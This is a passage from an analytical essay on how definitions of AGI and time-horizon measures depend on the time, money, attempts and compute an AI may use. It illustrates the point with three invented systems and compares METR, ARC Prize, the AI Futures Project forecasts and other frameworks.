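In the apple-picking model, the bottleneck is the agents' capability. Cunningham and Shetty assume that agent labour is plentiful and that the difficulty is reaching improvements that are harder to find. This fits METR's finding that cheaper experiments would barely have helped Opus 4.8. The two views are compatible if each generation of agents runs out of improvements it can find, but successive generations quickly become able to find harder ones. Tadepalli assumes that this happens, and that an AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon. If horizons on METR's tasks overstate progress on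 less clearly defined research, capability could be the bottleneck after all.

His model also leaves out the compute that experiments need. Experiments accounted for most of the cost in METR's test, and chips that are running experiments cannot also run AI researchers. Including experiments would probably make compute a tighter limit than it is in his model.

A definition of AGI based only on human time cannot capture this limit. Suppose two AI systems can both do research projects that take a person a month, but one needs 10 chips per project and the other needs 1,000. A company with 100,000 chips could run 10,000 projects at once with the first system and 100 with the second, although both have the same horizon. A graph of rising horizons would also look the same whether the compute needed for a given task was falling threefold a year or not falling at all. If research effort kept growing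 at its recent pace, self-sustaining acceleration would be possible in Tadepalli's model only in the first case.

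## Which systems count as a t-AGI under each rule?

To apply Ngo's definition to a real system, an evaluator must add a rule about what the AI may use. Five simple rules are possible. Under each, the system must still beat most experts on most cognitive tasks when each expert has time *t*. Here *w* is an expert's hourly cost.

| Rule | Extra condition on the AI |
|---|---|
| No limit | None. It may use any finite amount of time, money and tokens, and any number of attempts |
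| Same clock | It finishes within *t*, whatever it spends |
| Same money | It costs no more than *w* × *t*, however long it takes |
| Single attempt | It makes one run at each task, however long and expensive, and the evaluator judges the result of that run |
| Fixed token budget | It uses at most *N* tokens per task, with the same *N* for every *t* |

Ngo's own version is closest to having no limit. METR's published horizons combine single attempts with caps on tokens and time.

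### Three invented systems

Suppose that people cost $150 an hour and that three AI systems perform as follows.

| System | Human time of the task | What the system needs | What a person costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 hours | Half an hour and $20 | $1,200 |
| B | 4 hours | 2 hours and $200 | $600 |
| B | 40 hours | 200 hours and $30,000 | $6,000 |
| C | 1 hour | One attempt and $80 | $150 |
| C | 8 hours | 50 parallel attempts and $4,000 | $1,200 |

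To keep the example simple, assume that these figures hold for most cognitive tasks, that no system can do longer tasks than the ones listed, and that A and B need only one attempt. Each of C's attempts takes half an hour, and a reliable test picks out the one that worked. This is the longest *t* for which each system would count as a *t*-AGI:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8 hours | 40 hours | 8 hours |
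| Same clock | 8 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Same money | 8 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Single attempt | 8 hours | 40 hours | 1 hour |

B ranks far ahead of the others when running time and cost are unlimited. But on its longest tasks, it takes five times as long as a person and costs five times as much. If an AI may use no more time or money than a person, only B's four-hour tasks count, and A overtakes it. C ranks level with A if allowed 50 attempts, but far behind if allowed one.

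Whether B qualifies also depends on whether the clock counts calendar hours or working hours. A person who starts a 40-hour task on Monday morning finishes on Friday evening. B runs day and night, so its 200 hours take eight days and eight hours. If both had until the following Monday morning, B would be 32 hours late, and a 20% speed-up would be enough to make it a 40-hour AGI. If the clock counts only working hours, B would have to become five times as fast.

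The single-attempt rule has a similar gap, because "attempt" can mean a run or a submission. If C's 50 attempts are independent and together give it an even chance of success, each has only about a 1.4% chance. But if C could test its own answers and submit only the best one, an evaluator who counted submissions would see a single attempt by an 8-hour AGI. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, limits submissions. For its second benchmark, it gave AI systems two attempts per task and checked that at least two people had solved each task within two attempts (ARC Prize, 2025). This limit treats people and AI alike, but it doesn't restrict how many answers a system considers before submitting one.

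Under the equal-money rule, the result depends on how much the human experts charge. Per hour of human time, A costs $2.50, B costs $50 on four-hour tasks and $750 on 40-hour tasks, and C costs $80 and $500 respectively. Against experts who charge $30 an hour, A would still be an 8-hour AGI, but B and C would not qualify at any length listed. Against lawyers who charge $800 an hour, all three would qualify at the same lengths as they do with no limit. Lower AI prices have the same effect as higher human wages, so B could become a 40-hour AGI under this rule without improving at the tasks.

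Under a fixed token budget, which systems count depends on the choice of *N*. In AISI's security tests, the best models' 80% horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Under this rule, it would be equally correct to call those models "2-hour" or "14-hour" systems. The tests also don't show whether the models could do anything besides security work.

### Better and more cheaply

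Several definitions of advanced AI already include speed or cost. The oldest discussed here comes from the AI Impacts surveys, which ask AI researchers when they expect various milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the answers of 352 researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

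*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) uses the same wording for the 2023 survey. Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption." The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The wording is still in use. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of a group of forecasters, most of whom had some experience in AI, expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

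This is a strict equal-money rule. The machine has to be both cheaper and better than the worker on every task, rather than on most. The definition has no *t* because "every task" includes the longest ones. It also sets no separate condition on speed, so a cheap machine that took a month to do an hour's work might qualify, unless "better" includes speed.

None of the three invented systems can do anything close to "every task", but A fits the definition best because it does an eight-hour job for less than 2% of what a person costs. B is cheaper than people only on its shorter tasks. C may also fail the "unaided" condition. If a person has to look through its 50 attempts to find the good one, C is not doing the task alone, and that person's pay should count towards the cost.

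The surveys don't show how many years the cost condition adds to the forecasts. In the 2023 survey, the date for a 50% chance of automation was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Cost can't explain that gap, because the 2017 survey's question about occupations also required machines to work "better and more cheaply".

### Thirty times faster, on 5% of the compute

AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, came with a forecast of when an AI company would develop a "superhuman coder". The company must be able to run "30x as many agents as they have human research engineers" with 5% of its compute budget. Each agent must, on average, do the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. By the forecast's definition, this means finishing tasks in a thirtieth of the time, not writing or thinking 30 times as fast.

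The condition on copies limits the compute each agent can use. To meet it, a company with 500 engineers and 100,000 chips would have to run 15,000 agents on 5,000 chips, or three agents per chip at once.

A comes closest to this standard but falls well short. It finishes eight-hour tasks 16 times as fast as an ordinary expert, and its advantage over the company's best engineer would be smaller. It also uses too much compute. A costs $40 an hour to run, and if all of that pays for chips at $3 an hour, each copy uses about 13 chips. The company could then run 375 copies instead of 15,000 on its 5,000 chips. B is slower than A at everything it does, and C costs 200 times as much as A for each eight-hour task.

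The forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, also made their own version of METR's time horizon, which requires the AI to do each task at least as quickly and as cheaply as a person. This combines the equal-clock and equal-money rules. With both conditions, A would still be an 8-hour AGI, B a 4-hour AGI and C a 1-hour AGI. Lifland and Jurkovic thought the extra conditions made no difference for the models of early 2025, because METR had spent less on the agents than people would have cost. They estimated from METR's data that the agents were roughly five times as fast as people on average and cost perhaps a tenth to a fifth as much.

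Lifland and Jurkovic expected the remaining speed and cost requirements to delay the arrival of a superhuman coder by a median of only four months, with a range of two weeks to two and a half years. They disagreed far more about how long the tasks would have to be. Lifland's median was a horizon of ten years on METR's kind of task, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. At their median doubling time of four and a half months, that difference amounts to 28 months of steady progress, so the required task length mattered much more in this forecast than the speed and cost requirements.

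The AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027, has since moved to milestones without fixed multiples. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. Using 5% of the company's compute, it must be as productive by itself as all the human coders would be without AI. It can do this with a few fast copies or many slow ones. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project described the same milestone as the point when the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

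The change helps B. Suppose again that the company has 500 engineers, who together finish 500 forty-hour tasks a week. B costs $150 an hour to run, which pays for 50 chips, so 5,000 chips would support 100 copies. Running day and night, they would finish 84 of these tasks a week. The company would need about 600,000 chips before 5% of them could match its staff, and at that point B would qualify despite being slow. A could do all the company's eight-hour tasks with a tiny fraction of the compute, but it could never replace the staff if some of their work takes longer than eight hours and can't be split into shorter pieces.

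*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group's latest forecast, focuses on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This milestone comes roughly when a company "would rather fire all their human researchers" and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best researchers without AI. The headline definition sets no multiple for speed or number of copies, although the 2025 model allowed this AI 1% of the company's compute.

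The 2025 model's requirement for AI that is better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks comes close to Ngo's suggestion of measuring a share of the world's compute. The AI must be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, after three months' preparation with the resources of a large technology company. Because there might not be enough chips to do all of these jobs at once, it only has to be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI compute. A system that can do every job could therefore still fail because it needs too many chips for each worker it replaces. Of the three invented systems, A would be best placed on compute and B on the length of the tasks it can do.

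### Efficiency as part of intelligence

ARC Prize treats efficiency as part of intelligence. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which it published in September 2026, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire *any* skill a human can, as *efficiently* as a human can". ARC Prize therefore plots each system's score against its cost per task. Its *Leaderboard* explains that intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources".

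An early result shows why it reports both numbers. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 became the first AI to pass the nominal human baseline on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that need no specialist knowledge. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the preview scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. At $150 an hour, $20,000 would pay a person for more than three weeks of full-time work on a single puzzle. The preview was a real example of a system like B, which does well with no limit but has no chance on the same budget as a person. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the two people who tested the benchmark's original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

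The foundation's contests instead fix the budget first. Contestants get $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. The winning system in 2025 spent 20 cents per task and scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. Commercial models soon scored much higher but cost more. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* compares GPT-5.2, which scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, with the human testers, who received $5 per task. At those prices, the model could have attempted each task twice for less than one tester's fee. The testers also received $115 to $150 for showing up, which would widen the gap.

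But efficiency can be measured in actions or in money. On ARC-AGI-3, where players have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That count excludes the cost of running the test, which was between about $17,000 and $48,000 for most of the settings ARC Prize tried.

Cheaper settings often scored higher. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort, because it finished the games in fewer moves. A different scaffold, which kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next, raised the score to 99.9% and lowered the cost to $18,817. A budget alone therefore doesn't fully specify a test, since the scaffold and reasoning effort can affect the score more than the amount spent.

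ARC Prize's reporting method favours A, which would sit at the low-cost end of the chart. B might score higher, but one of its long tasks costs three times the $10,000 limit that the leaderboard's notes give for a whole run. (The September chart includes Astra, so the foundation evidently doesn't apply that limit to every system.) C would lose most of its advantage if it had only two attempts and couldn't test its answers first.

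### Speed as one ability among ten

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead draws on the tests that psychologists use on people. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its cognitive abilities. It divides those abilities into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total, and a system needs 100% to qualify. One of the areas is speed, described as "the ability to perform simple cognitive tasks quickly".

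The speed area has ten parts, including reading and writing speed, simple arithmetic, reaction time, and how quickly and accurately someone can move a mouse pointer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 write faster than any typist, but each earned only three of the ten available points for speed. GPT-5's overall score was still more than twice as high, at 57% compared with 27%.

In principle, a system that was extremely slow at everything could still score 90%, but it could not reach AGI, because skill in other areas cannot make up for a lack of speed. However, the tests cover only simple tasks, so they would not show whether a system needs half an hour or 200 hours to write a large program. The score also leaves out monetary cost and the number of copies that can run.

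Of the three invented systems, A would probably score best in the speed area, since a system that finishes eight hours of work in half an hour is likely to be quick at simple things too. This is a guess, because an agent can be fast over a long task and still take several seconds to respond to a signal. B's 40-hour tasks would not directly raise its score, because the framework tests separate abilities rather than long projects. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not trying to predict automation.

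### Which rule suits which purpose?

An evaluation of what a well-funded attacker could do with AI should set the limits as high as the attacker could. If B's 40-hour tasks included breaking into a company's network, the $30,000 cost would not deter a government or a large criminal group. The eight-day run would be a problem only if the company fixed the weakness in that time. C would also be dangerous, because an attacker can usually tell which of 50 attempts got in. An evaluation that allowed one attempt and a few hundred dollars would miss both dangers.

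Nobody can run a test with no limit, so a safety evaluation needs to state how much a plausible attacker might spend. The right amount depends on the threat. An attacker who needs to find one weakness anywhere can afford far more per success than one who has to break into thousands of accounts.

For predictions about jobs, equal money is a better starting point. An employer has little reason to replace a $6,000 week of work with a $30,000 run of B, but a strong reason to replace it with A. The comparison has to use the pay of the people who do the job. By Ord's disputed figure of up to $350 an hour, even o3 would have failed the equal-money rule against an engineer on tasks at its full time horizon.

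The comparison should also include the cost of checking the AI's work. For most office work, a sensible rule would allow one attempt, or as many as the employer can afford to check. Some jobs also have deadlines, so running time matters too. A customer on the telephone will not wait two hours for an answer, however cheap it is. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* suggests that where longer tasks are not harder for AI, running speed or the gain in a worker's productivity may be more economically relevant than a time horizon. Measuring either requires recording the AI's speed and cost.

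On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices, METR found no significant relation between a job's price and whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. A horizon in dollars instead of human time, such as "$500 tasks", would therefore have meant very little.

Finishing sooner is valuable in research, but an AI's speed only helps with work it can do. Suppose a project involves ten experiments that each take a person eight hours to program, and each experiment depends on the one before. A would finish the programming in five hours, compared with two working weeks for a person. If the project also includes a 40-hour task that cannot be divided, A could not finish that task, and B would need more than eight days for it alone. The best arrangement might be to use A for the short stages and a human for the long one, but a ranking by any of the five rules would not show this.

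Forecasters have started to measure directly how much AI speeds up programming. The AI Futures Project said in August that it was unclear what time horizon, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder. It gave more weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2 at the time and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20. He assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

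Events have since moved faster than that. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They conclude that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, a bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

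A measured speed-up at an AI company already reflects the agents' running time, cost and failed attempts, and the effort of checking their work, because all of these reduce what the company gains from using them. These factors differ in other settings, so a large speed-up at one AI company shows little about what an attacker could do with the agents or how much they would help in a hospital.

### A software horizon is not enough

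Unlike the invented systems, which were each equally good at most cognitive tasks, real systems are better at some than others. METR's best-known time horizons come mostly from software work, so a horizon of around a working week does not make the best recent models one-week AGIs under any of the five rules.

In 2025, METR compared nine benchmarks from different fields. Many of the human times were estimates, and METR considers each result noisy, but the differences between benchmarks are much too large to be noise.

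| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | How fast it was growing |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, mathematics contests | 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | At a similar rate |
| Driving a Tesla | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

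A model with a software horizon of 100 minutes would have had a horizon of between 1 and 2.5 minutes for operating a computer. METR describes computer use as about two years behind software. If the two horizons keep growing at the same rate, both the two-year lag and the ratio between them will stay the same. Driving was falling further behind because its horizon grew by only 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with 13 months in a field that doubles every four months.

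Some kinds of work, such as answering questions about videos, have no useful horizon. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline suggests that its accuracy would not fall to 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. That would not have made it a 16-hour AGI for video, because a question about a long film may depend on a few short scenes, and a person can skip through the rest.

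The comparison also leaves out much of the economy. METR points out that the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy for developers to train on. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by factors of hundreds or thousands.

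Hendrycks and colleagues found the same unevenness in abilities. GPT-5, whose horizon on METR's tasks was over two hours, got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. But it got none of the ten points for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them, which many month-long jobs require.

Ngo requires a system to win on "most" cognitive tasks, so it can have weak areas and still qualify. How many it can have depends on how an evaluator counts tasks, which Ngo does not specify. For example, a system might have a 40-hour horizon in software and similar work, but a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter for anything that involves operating a computer by sight. Assuming, generously, that it also beats most experts on tasks of those lengths, it is a 40-hour AGI if 60% of cognitive tasks are of the first kind, but a 24-minute to one-hour AGI if 60% are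 of the second.

An evaluator might weight types of task equally, by the hours people spend on them, or by the wages people earn for them. Changing the weights in this example changes the result by a factor of 40 to 100, whereas changing the allowance in the invented example changed B's result by a factor of ten at most.
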